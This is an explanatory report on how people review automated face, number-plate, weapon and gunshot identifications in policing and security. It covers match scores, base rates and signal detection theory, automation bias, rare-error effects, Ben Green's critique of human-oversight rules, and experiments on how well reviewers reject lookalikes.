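# Human review of automated identifications in security: training, verification and the cost of skipping them

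## How an automated match leads to a stop, a search or an arrest

Automated identification is the use of software to recognise a person, a vehicle or an object in a photograph, a video or a sound recording. Police forces use it to identify people in security footage and to find wanted cars by their number plates. Passport offices, shops, stadiums and schools run similar systems. A person usually judges whether the software's result is right, and then someone, often a different person, stops a passer-by, searches a bag or applies for an arrest warrant. The combined accuracy of the software and the people using it is what matters to those affected.

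When Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues began work on face recognition in the mid-1960s, human experts had to mark the landmarks on each photograph by hand before a computer could compare the distances between them, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Now the computer compares the faces first, and a person checks the result.

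### Three ways to compare a face

The simplest use is one-to-one comparison, in which the software compares two images to test whether they show the same person. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it, and so does a passport gate. Biometrics specialists call this "verification", but from here on this report uses the word in its usual everyday sense, to mean that a person has checked something.

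A one-to-many search compares a picture of an unknown person, the probe image, with a gallery of stored pictures. The FBI had more than 65 million criminal photographs available for matching in July 2023. Every police force in England and Wales searches a shared library of custody photographs after crimes, and together they run thousands of searches a month, according to the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025). Officers in South Wales and Gwent can also photograph someone who will not or cannot give a name and run a search from a phone.

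In live scanning, police point a camera at a street or an entrance, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist, a gallery that the police draw up for that operation. At least thirteen forces in England and Wales have tried it or use it now. Officers beside a live camera have only their list, whereas a detective who runs a search already has a crime and a picture of a suspect. Almost no one who walks past the camera is on the list, so even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms.

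### One search, step by step

Suppose a detective has a still from a shop's security camera. She sends it to a colleague with access to the software, which finds the face, crops it and shrinks it, typically to a square of between 112 and 256 pixels a side. The National Academies point out that skin pores and single hairs disappear at that size. A neural network then converts this image into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on labelled photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people, whatever the lighting, the pose or the years between the pictures. The software compares the still's template with each template in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two are.

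The system's owner can set a threshold, a score that two images must exceed before the software reports a match. Live scanning needs one, because otherwise the system would send an alert, a report that it has found somebody on the list, for every passer-by. Lowering the threshold raises the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above it, while raising the threshold makes the software miss more people who are in the gallery.

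The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) measures that trade-off. Britain's measurement institute tested one supplier's software on good-quality photographs, with about 180,000 other faces in the gallery. At a threshold of 2,010, the software returned a false match in 5 percent of searches for people who were not in the gallery. At 7,727, it missed 5 percent of the people who were in the gallery. Between 3,052 and 3,981, it made neither error.

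Detectives usually search with no threshold. The software then returns a candidate list of the most similar gallery images, in order of score. It fills the list even if the gallery doesn't contain the person in the still, in which case every face on the list belongs to a lookalike, a different person whose image scores high (research papers say "non-mate"). The FBI's system returned between 2 and 50 photographs, according to the GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), an audit for the US Congress. For its test, the National Physical Laboratory assumed a list of up to 200 images for a search after a crime and up to six for one on an officer's phone.

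Detectives accept such a loose setting because their pictures are often bad. With well-lit, front-facing photographs, the best algorithms of 2023 found the right entry among 12 million people in 99.9 percent of searches. The National Academies also describe a search of a gallery that size with a heavily blurred photograph, in which one algorithm ranked the right person 16th and another ranked him 42nd. Such a result gives the police a lead they would not otherwise have had, but somebody must reject 15 or 41 wrong people before reaching the right one. Even when the right person ranks first, the match can be hard to trust. The US standards agency, NIST (2019), reported that for at least 5 percent of the images it tested, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones.

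The list goes to a reviewer. In England and Wales, a specially trained operator decides whether anyone on it matches and passes a likely match to the investigating officer for further checks. At the NYPD, New York City's police department, investigators in a dedicated section compare the eyes, ears, nose, chin and any scars or tattoos, then look into the candidate's background, and a supervisor reviews the result. The NYPD defines a match that passes this review as an investigative lead that does not by itself justify an arrest.

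After that, police can act on the match without seeing the images that were compared. The operator sends the detective a name, perhaps with a score. The detective may question the suspect, show his photograph to a witness or ask a judge for a warrant. The officer who carries out the warrant may belong to another force and have seen nothing else. With live scanning, all this happens in one encounter. The system sends the camera still and the watchlist picture to nearby officers, who compare the two and decide whether to approach the person.

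### Why a 93 percent match is not a 93 percent chance

Police officers and reporters often give the score as a percentage. The ACLU of Florida's complaint in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), which gives one side's account of Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida, quotes an officer's notes recording "a 93% match on facial features". Biometric Update, a trade publication, correctly called the number a similarity score in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Reason magazine's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) instead reported that the software had identified Dillon as the suspect "with 93 percent confidence".

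One problem with match scores is that each developer chooses its own scale. The National Academies give 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3 as examples, and the useful thresholds in the British test were scores in the thousands. Developers also spread their scores differently within the range, and no standard governs what a given value means, so a 93 from one product may mean something entirely different from a 93 from another.

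Even a better scale would not make a score the probability that two pictures show the same man, because that probability also depends on facts outside the pictures. If an offender's photograph is not in the gallery, the search still returns whoever looks most like him, and that person may well score 93 even though there is no chance that he is the offender. When testers put one adult sister's photograph among 12 million others and searched with a picture of the other sister, every algorithm returned the sister as the closest match. Bad pictures cause the opposite error, since a blurred still of the right man can score lower than a sharp picture of the wrong one. An officer who reads "93% match" in an email does not have the information needed to turn that score into a probability. An analyst would need to know how often true pairs and false pairs reach 93 with pictures of that quality, and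 how likely the gallery was to contain the offender.

### Number plates, weapons, gunshots and fingerprints

Fingerprint searches work in almost the same way as face searches. The software ranks stored prints by their similarity to a mark from a crime scene, and an examiner compares the top candidates with the mark by eye.

A number-plate reader turns a photograph of a plate into letters and digits and looks them up in a list of wanted vehicles. The camera may misread a character, or the list may be out of date. An officer can discover only the first error by reading the plate.

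Weapon detection software learns from examples what guns look like and needs no gallery of individuals. When a shape on camera resembles a gun closely enough, the software sends the frame to a guard or a monitoring centre. The reviewer has to decide what the object is, and can often watch the seconds before and after. Gunshot detectors use microphones placed around a district. When they pick up a bang, software classifies it and estimates its location from the differences in arrival time. In some systems, a trained listener plays the clip before a dispatcher sends a patrol. Even a correct gunshot alert does not identify a person, so the officers who arrive must decide whether anyone they meet is connected with the noise.

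### Review and corroboration

Two quite different activities go by the name of "checking the match".

- A second officer compares the still with the suspect's licence photograph and agrees that they show the same man. That is review.
- The suspect's employer produces a record that he was at work 300 miles away at the time. That is corroboration, here of the kind that clears him.

Review is a person's examination of the same images or recording that the system used. Corroboration here means evidence for or against the identification that does not derive from the system's result, such as an alibi, bank records or phone location data. The word usually refers only to supporting evidence, but an investigator who looks for it honestly has to be ready to find evidence against the identification.

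The difference matters most when the candidate is a lookalike. The software picked him because he resembles the offender, and the first reviewer and any second reviewer will see the same resemblance. The work record doesn't depend on his appearance, so it provides independent evidence for or against the match.

A reviewer with two sharp, full-size photographs may notice a mole or scar that disappeared when the software shrank the picture. A mark that appears on only one face can be enough to rule the candidate out. Blurred stills, which are common in criminal cases, may not show such details.

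If a witness picks the candidate's photograph out of a police line-up, that does not corroborate the match, though it appears to. The ACLU of Florida argues that the choice merely repeats the match. The software selected the candidate because he looks like the offender, and the police chose the other photographs because they look like the candidate, so he will tend to be the closest to what the witness remembers. This is a litigant's argument, but its logic does not depend on the facts of the lawsuit. The witness's memory is a separate source, and a witness can always reject the whole array, but the witness is still judging a resemblance that the software has already selected for. A search of number-plate records for the suspect's car is separate evidence because it does not depend on that resemblance, though it is weaker than a work record, since people travel in other people's cars.

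British police terminology for live scanning partly reflects this distinction. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls an alert "true" once officers judge that the two images show the same person, and "confirmed" only after they have dealt with that person face to face.

### Who the human is

Policies tend to refer to "a human" or "a trained officer", as if one job were involved. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, found two distinct jobs inside the Australian passport office alone. Reviewers there had a little training and looked through candidate lists as one of many checks on an application. A handful of specialist examiners, some of whom gave evidence in court, made detailed comparisons in the cases of suspected fraud that reviewers had flagged. Elsewhere the check may fall to people with neither background.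 Arrangements vary from one organisation to the next, but a typical division looks like this:

| Person | Usually sees | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software operator | The probe image, the full candidate list, the scores | The other evidence in the case |
| Examiner | Both images at full size, with time to study them | Any say over which cases arrive |
| Control-room guard | The alert and the live camera view | Time, and knowledge of the person on screen |
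| Shop worker | Two face pictures and the customer | The reason the person is on the list |
| Dispatcher | A short message and a location | The image or recording itself |
| Arresting officer | A name or a warrant, and the suspect in person | The images, the other candidates, the scores |

The arresting officer can see the suspect more clearly than anyone else involved, including details such as scars and height, but often knows the least about the evidence. An operator who knows that the still image was too dark to be worth much can fix this only by giving the officer that warning along with the name.

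### Measuring the whole chain

The UK government maintains that a trained officer always checks what a live system has found, and that this makes a wrongful arrest "far less likely". Most published accuracy figures cannot show whether this is true, because they leave out the officer's check. White and colleagues criticised the standard American tests for this, since they record whether the right face reaches the candidate list but not what a reviewer does with it. The National Physical Laboratory also excluded the operator's decision from its evaluation.

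The College of Policing defines the accuracy of live facial recognition as that of the technology and the human decision combined. However, the two rates it prescribes count only alerts. One is the share of people on the watchlist who trigger an alert when they pass the camera, and the other is the share of all passers-by who trigger a false alert. A team of officers that dismissed every false alert would therefore report the same figures as a team that stopped every person the system flagged. To tell the teams apart, a force would also have to record how many false alerts led to a stop and how many true alerts officers dismissed.

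## What probability and human-factors theory predict about human checks

A force that kept those two counts would know what share of true alerts and what share of false alerts its officers act on. With a few facts about the crowd and the software, it could then calculate how much the officers' check is worth. The examples in this section use invented round numbers.

### Nineteen alerts from 100,000 faces

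Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera in a day, and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 percent of those 10, which gives 9 true alerts. It also raises a false alert for 1 in 10,000 of the others, which gives about 10 more. Only 47 percent of the 19 alerts are correct, despite the low false alert rate, because people who aren't on the watchlist outnumber those who are by about 10,000 to 1.

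A reviewer who then checks these alerts might pass 70 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones, meaning that she judges both pictures to show the same person. On average, 6.3 true alerts and 2 false ones would remain, raising the share that are correct from 47 to 76 percent. But she would also dismiss nearly 3 true alerts, so those wanted people would not be stopped. A reviewer who passes every alert leaves the share at 47 percent, as does one who dismisses alerts at random, because random dismissal removes true and false alerts in equal proportion.

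Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds. The odds that a passer-by is wanted start at 1 to 10,000. An alert multiplies them by 9,000, to 0.9 to 1, because the software flags 90 percent of wanted people and 0.01 percent of everyone else. The reviewer approves 70 percent of correct alerts and 20 percent of false ones, so an approval multiplies the odds by 3.5, to 3.15 to 1, which is a probability of 76 percent.

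The reviewer's factor of 3.5 is modest, and the final figure depends heavily on the share of alerts that are correct before she reviews them. With one wanted person in the crowd instead of 10, only 8 percent of alerts are correct. The same reviewer raises that to 24 percent, so about three out of four people she passes on to officers would be innocent.

### What a larger gallery does

The false alert rate of 1 in 10,000 is per passer-by, but the software compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist. If the list has 1,000 faces, the false match rate per comparison has to be as low as 1 in 10 million to keep false alerts at that level.

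The expected number of false matches in a search is the size of the gallery multiplied by the false match rate. A search of 40 million licence photographs at a rate of one in a million produces about 40 lookalikes above the threshold. If the offender is in the gallery and scores above the threshold, he is one of about 41 people, and an officer who picked one at random would be right about 2.4 percent of the time. Choosing by rank improves on a random pick, though it may help very little with a poor-quality still.

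The lookalikes won't be a random sample of the gallery. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, note that accuracy depends mostly on how many people in the gallery share a demographic group with the person in the probe image. Doubling the number of men in the gallery makes searches for men less accurate and barely affects searches for women.

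A search without a threshold always produces a top candidate, even when the offender is not in the gallery. Argueta and colleagues relied on this to build their experiment. They searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 booking photographs that contained no pictures of the person they were searching for, and each search returned a top candidate.

The top candidate from a large gallery is also likely to be a closer lookalike, just as the tallest person in a stadium is usually taller than the tallest person in a classroom. Earlier research that Argueta and colleagues review found that the scores of different-person pairs rise as a gallery grows, while the scores of true pairs stay much the same. A police force that adds millions of licence photographs to its gallery is more likely to include the offender, but if he still isn't there, the innocent person at the top of the list will look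 more like him than before.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers each accept 20 percent of false matches, and police act only when both accept a match. If their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely, both will accept only 4 percent of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the same lookalikes fool both, they will still accept 20 percent. The European Union's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications, and the value of that second check depends partly on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

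Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 100 false matches, of which 20 are striking lookalikes and 80 are weak ones. Each reviewer passes 80 percent of the striking lookalikes and 5 percent of the weak ones, or 20 matches in all. Both reviewers will pass about 13 of the striking lookalikes and almost none of the weak ones. Together they let through about 13 percent of false matches, rather than the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent, only because some faces are harder than others.

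Requiring two approvals also loses more true matches. If each reviewer passes 70 percent of them, the pair will pass between 49 and 70 percent. In the live-scanning example, two independent reviewers would leave 4.4 true alerts and 0.4 false ones. Of the remaining alerts, 92 percent would be correct, but more than half of the wanted people would be missed.

Reviewers who work side by side have further reasons to make the same mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that, on tasks with automated aids, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the automation, and just as likely to miss a problem it had failed to report. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which two people searched the same images together, with no gain in the number of rare targets they found.

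Corroboration avoids this shared weakness. In the earlier search, which produced one offender and 40 lookalikes, suppose phone records would place 90 percent of offenders near the scene but only 1 percent of the people the software wrongly picked from a national gallery. A candidate whose phone was near the scene would then have a 69 percent chance of being the offender, compared with 8 percent for a candidate approved by the 70/20 reviewer alone. A candidate who passed both checks would have an 89 percent chance. The 1 percent is an assumption, and it would be much too low for a gallery of people who all live in one town.

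### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A reviewer who passes very few false matches may be good at comparing faces, or she may just reject almost everything. Psychologists distinguish the two with signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty. In the model, every pair of faces gives the reviewer some impression of likeness. Pairs showing the same person give a stronger impression on average than pairs showing different people, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off.

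Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers calculate both from the reviewer's pass rates:

d' = z(share of true pairs passed) − z(share of false pairs passed)

c = −½ × [z(share of true pairs passed) + z(share of false pairs passed)]

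The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. For the 70/20 reviewer, the z values are 0.52 and −0.84, which give a d' of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. Someone who guesses has a d' of 0. A reviewer leans towards "different" when c is positive and towards "same" when it is negative.

The table applies this to the 19 alerts from the live camera. All three reviewers have a d' of 1.37 and differ only in their criterion.

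| Reviewer | True alerts passed, of 9 | False alerts passed, of 10 | Share of passed alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (c = 0.96) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Moderate (c = 0.16) | 6.3 | 2.0 | 76% |
| Lenient (c = −0.60) | 8.1 | 4.7 | 63% |

A supervisor who tells staff to reject matches whenever in doubt can make a lenient reviewer strict without making her better at comparing faces. To catch more false matches without rejecting more true ones, the supervisor has to raise d', the reviewers' ability to tell true matches from false ones, perhaps with clearer pictures or more skilled staff.

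In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used these measures to test 801 untrained volunteers on clear, passport-style photographs. The false pairs were ones that commercial algorithms would wrongly match at various thresholds. Volunteers passed 67 percent of the true pairs and between 8.5 and 21 percent of the false ones, so the invented 70/20 reviewer is fairly realistic. Their d' was 1.81 for lookalikes that would match only at a loose threshold and 1.24 for those that would still match at a much stricter one.

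Their c also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18. Edakoth and colleagues interpret this as a weaker bias towards answering "different", but a simpler explanation is that the volunteers kept the same cut-off while the lookalikes became more alike. That change moves the midpoint between the two ranges, which lowers c. The volunteers saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which algorithmic setting each came from, and the researchers calculated both values from the same true pairs.

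A strict threshold is still safer overall for avoiding false matches. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a million comparisons between different people produce 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers like these would accept about 85. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be 10 false matches, and reviewers would accept about 2. But at the stricter threshold they would be roughly two and a half times as likely to accept each false match they saw.

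### How automation changes the person who checks

These calculations treat a reviewer's pass rates as fixed. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, suggests that these rates depend on what she has seen of the machine's output, what else she has to do and how often she finds an error.

Much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots to fly scenarios in which they could wrongly rely on automated systems. They define automation bias as the use of automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful searching and thinking. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine despite evidence against it, as when a guard stops a customer whose face plainly differs from the watchlist picture. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because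 the machine did not report it, as when a guard overlooks a banned man at the door because no alert has sounded. A rule that someone must review every alert can prevent only errors of commission, because errors of omission happen when there is no alert to review.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the same researchers tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who had only the instruments. In their study of crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

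The term "over-reliance" may be misleading. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that several different mechanisms can make people look over-reliant on a computer, and that training and new procedures do not address all of them. An organisation that blames every missed error on too much trust may therefore choose the wrong remedy.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This describes a control-room guard who watches a dozen screens and answers a radio better than a passport examiner with two photographs. It also suggests that a guard who does well in a quiet test may do worse on shift, and that telling him to concentrate will not free any attention.

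### When errors are rare

People often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using the kind of search baggage screeners do for knives. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a game about finding illegal items, players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

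Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in ordinary work, where cancer was rare, than in the session, where half the cases had it.

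The rare event in a reviewer's work depends on the system. If a live camera produces eleven false alerts for every true one, wanted people are rare among the alerts, and officers may dismiss a true match. At a passport gate, almost everyone carries their own passport, so impostors are rare and staff may let one through. More accurate software makes police review more like passport checks, because reviewers see fewer false matches, and those they do see are closer lookalikes.

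Part of this follows from signal detection theory, even for a reviewer whose attention never lapses. If a reviewer with a d' of 1.37 wants to make as few mistakes as possible and half of the matches she sees are false, her best criterion is 0. She then passes 75 percent of true matches and 25 percent of false ones. When only one match in ten is false, her best criterion is −1.61, and she passes 99 percent of true matches and 82 percent of false ones. Her overall error rate falls from 25 to 9 percent, but she stops fewer than one false match in five. To return her criterion to 0, her employer would have to persuade her that passing a false match is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one.

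Real reviewers seem to shift in the same direction, though less far. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people in a study by Papesh and Goldinger missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of the mismatches when only a tenth were. But the evidence on faces is mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two other studies that found no significant difference in performance and several that found a shift in criterion.

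*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for either rare or common targets. Clear instructions about the consequences of each error might correct a shifted criterion, but they would do little for a reviewer whose mind is wandering. In the experiments that tried working in pairs and slower responses, only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback on performance helped, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this also increased false alarms.

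Frequent false alerts can instead make people stop paying attention to the system. Parasuraman and Riley call this disuse of automation and distinguish it from misuse, which is relying on automation too much. An officer who has stopped eleven innocent people for each wanted one has good reason to doubt the next alert, and may dismiss it without comparing the pictures. The same officer might accept every result from a system with a better record. A police force can't tell from theory which of these will happen, and Parasuraman and Riley caution that large differences between individuals make people's use of automation hard to predict.

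### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that if reviewers defer to the software, lose concentration and miss rare errors, a law that requires human review might do harm by making people feel safe. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven, which include Washington State's law on facial recognition, defines "meaningful" precisely.

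Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They accept wrong advice from algorithms and override good advice, and an explanation of an algorithm's answer can make them trust that answer more even when it is wrong. He concludes that legislators who wrongly believe a person will catch the errors will allow tools they would otherwise have rejected. He also argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

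Green adds that oversight rules shift blame from those who deploy a system to those who use it. After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system and the city's police chief all blamed the people who had used it. Green holds the companies and the chief more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

Green also points to an old puzzle about automation. Agencies adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. He thinks finding those mistakes is harder than the job the staff had before.

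The live-scanning example suggests that the puzzle is less serious than it looks, at least for faces. The reviewer who passes 20 percent of false alerts is far less accurate than software that wrongly flags 1 innocent person in 10,000, but she still removes 8 of the 10 false alerts because she only has to notice some differences that the software missed. The untrained volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues rejected about 80 percent of even the hardest false matches. A reviewer with two sharp photographs may find a detail, such as a mole, that shows whether they are of the same person. Much of Green's evidence, by contrast, comes from predictions that a judge cannot check, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again.

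That only partly answers Green. The volunteers had good pictures and no time limit, and they never saw the algorithm's result, so the experiment could not show how much automation bias would have weakened their judgement. They also rejected a third of the true pairs. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

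Green accepts that better design could probably improve oversight, for example by making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's, but he doubts it could remove the problem. He proposes that an agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. A police force could supply some of that evidence by testing its reviewers on the kind of pictures they handle at work, with the software's answers on the screen, but a written policy that a trained officer reviews every match would not be enough.

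Green's point about blame would still hold even with a good test result. If a reviewer stops 80 percent of false matches, her chief can still discipline her for missing the other 20 percent, although she chose neither the software nor its threshold.

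## Experiments on how well reviewers and witnesses reject a lookalike

Psychologists have tested people on unfamiliar faces for decades, often by showing them two photographs and asking whether they are of the same person. The average participant gets 10 to 30 percent of the answers wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, although a few people make almost no mistakes and others barely do better than chance. In the older tests, researchers chose the non-matching faces from fairly small collections. A face search picks the faces closest to the probe image from millions, so people who check its results may make more errors than participants did in the older tests.

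### Eight faces from a million passports

White and colleagues ran the first published test of how well people judge candidate lists from the kind of search that a passport office runs. They used real Australian passport photographs of people who had agreed to take part in research, and searched for each one in a database of more than a million. The software returned the eight most similar faces, all of them strangers. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with a photograph from the applicant's previous passport application. Participants had to say whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, pick out the face. Passport staff do the same to catch people who apply for a second passport under a false name.

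In the first experiment, 36 students each worked through 300 lists, with no time limit on each and no feedback. They were right on 45 percent of the lists for adults in their forties, 41 percent for teenagers and young adults, and 39 percent for children. The children's older photographs went back six years on average, compared with almost ten for the adults, but children's faces change faster.

Choosing at random among the nine possible answers would have been right 11 percent of the time, and the students did better than that, so they clearly got some information from the faces. But they would have done better still, scoring 50 percent, by answering "not there" every time. They must have picked strangers as well as overlooking the applicant, because he was present in only half of the lists and they made mistakes on more than half.

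The age of the photographs explains some of the errors because it makes the applicant harder to find, but it can't explain why people picked somebody from a list that did not include him. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the size of the database. In an earlier experiment by Vicki Bruce and her colleagues, people made errors on 30 percent of ten-face line-ups that the researchers had assembled from photographs taken on the same day. Software that can search millions of passports finds closer lookalikes than a researcher with a small collection can.

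The second experiment brought in passport staff, comparing 24 reviewers and seven specialist examiners with 48 untrained students and members of the public. Each participant saw 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each.

| Group | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Untrained people | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 69.1% |

The reviewers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and staff there who used the software checked about 60 candidate lists a day. The reviewers still did no better than people who had never seen such a list. Length of service made no difference among the reviewers or among the examiners. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent, so an office could gain far more by assigning its best people to the task than by waiting for its staff to gain experience.

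The examiners did better than everyone else because they rejected more lookalikes. They missed the applicant about as often as the others did, but they picked far fewer strangers, whether or not the applicant was on the list. The experiment could not show whether this was due to training, natural ability or years of working alongside other specialists.

Seven examiners are too few to measure their lead precisely, but professionals also did better in a later test. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that in a study by Phillips and colleagues, students made errors more than 30 percent of the time on average and professional groups less than 10 percent. The passport experiment may have understated examiners' ability, since 18 seconds leaves little more than two seconds per face. Other studies found that examiners' expertise shows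 most clearly when they have longer to look.

White and colleagues conclude that, in conditions like theirs, the whole system is about half as accurate as the published figure for the software. That rule is too simple, because the 48 percent figure combines two different errors and depends on half the lists containing a match. The researchers cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so nearly every list in a real office contains only strangers. Staff who know this will probably lean towards "not there", so they should wrongly flag fewer honest applicants than in the experiment and miss more fraudsters. An examiner also looks at the cases that passport reviewers flag, so a wrong pick does not lead directly to an accusation.

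Detectives may well be more inclined to accept a match, because they run a search hoping to find the offender. The experiment doesn't show how that hope affects their choice.

### Longer lists and better software

People who do reasonably well at comparing two photographs can do badly with a longer list, because each added face is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a reviewer judges each face separately and wrongly accepts 8.5 percent of lookalikes, the average that Edakoth and colleagues found for the weakest lookalikes in their experiment on single pairs. Her chance of rejecting all eight strangers on a list is 0.915 to the eighth power, or 49 percent. If she accepts 21 percent, the average for the strongest lookalikes, her chance falls to 15 percent. This calculation is rough, because real reviewers compare the candidates with each other and the lower-ranked faces are weaker lookalikes.

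Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how list length affects inexperienced and experienced reviewers. The experienced group worked for the Australian government and saw lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces, according to Argueta and colleagues. Experience again gave little protection. With 100 faces, both groups picked more strangers, found the right person less often, took longer and felt less confident.

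The response times suggest why. People who answered correctly tended to do so quickly, but when their search failed, they guessed, often wrongly. A detective should therefore trust a candidate less if a colleague picked it after a long search than if she spotted it straight away. This finding applies to searching through lists and does not mean that an examiner should rush a detailed comparison of two faces.

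Police lists can be longer than any in the experiment. One in a Michigan case had 243 faces. A shorter list would give reviewers fewer chances to pick a stranger, but it would also exclude some offenders. A list of ten would have left out the man in the National Academies' blurred photograph, whom two algorithms ranked 16th and 42nd.

The software in the passport experiment was a leading product in 2013, when it placed the right photograph among the top eight in about 90 percent of searches of 1.6 million police photographs. Current software does much better, but it is also better at finding strangers who look like the person in the probe image. Those strangers fill the rest of the list, and the reviewer still has to reject them.

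In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?*, Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from an older algorithm with lists from a newer one based on deep learning. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, people who worked with the newer lists picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and were less likely to reject the whole list when the person was not on it.

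This does not justify a police force going back to old software. New software puts more offenders on the list, and a reviewer can't find somebody who isn't on it. White and colleagues included the applicant in half of their lists by design, so their scores don't measure how well the software finds him. The newer research does suggest that the strangers on their lists were easier to reject than those reviewers see today.

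### The false matches that current software makes

A border officer or a constable beside a live camera usually judges one pair of pictures instead of a list. Edakoth and colleagues tested that decision in research funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. They started with clear photographs of 2,091 people and had each of four commercial algorithms compare every pair of people except twins, which produced almost nine million scores in total.

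For each algorithm, the researchers then found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one pair of strangers in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million. These four thresholds marked out three bands of increasing strictness. From each band, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers, to give participants its hardest cases. Each of the 801 untrained volunteers saw nine of these pairs and three pairs that showed the same person, all selected with the same algorithm. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from complete certainty that it showed different people to complete certainty that it showed the same person.

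| Band | Share of stranger pairs scoring above the band's lower and upper limits | False pairs accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Strictest | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

The middle acceptance rate can be calculated from the published values of d' and c. Most of the decline came between the middle band and the strictest. Between the first band and the middle one, the margins of error for d' overlap.

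Volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues detected 91.5 percent of the false pairs in the loosest band and 79 percent in the strictest. The share they wrongly accepted more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection of false matches fell by more than half, but their figures show a smaller drop.

The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. A police force that treated that answer as a possible lead would let through more false matches.

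Volunteers accepted only 67 percent of the true pairs, but these were also hard cases, because the researchers chose the ones with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold. Every true pair therefore scored higher than every false one. A threshold of one in a million would have separated them perfectly, while the volunteers made mistakes on both kinds, including up to a fifth of the false pairs. This is not a fair comparison of people and software, because the way the researchers selected the pairs guaranteed the software's result. But it does suggest that an agency with good photographs should consider a stricter threshold before it relies on untrained staff to catch false matches at a looser one.

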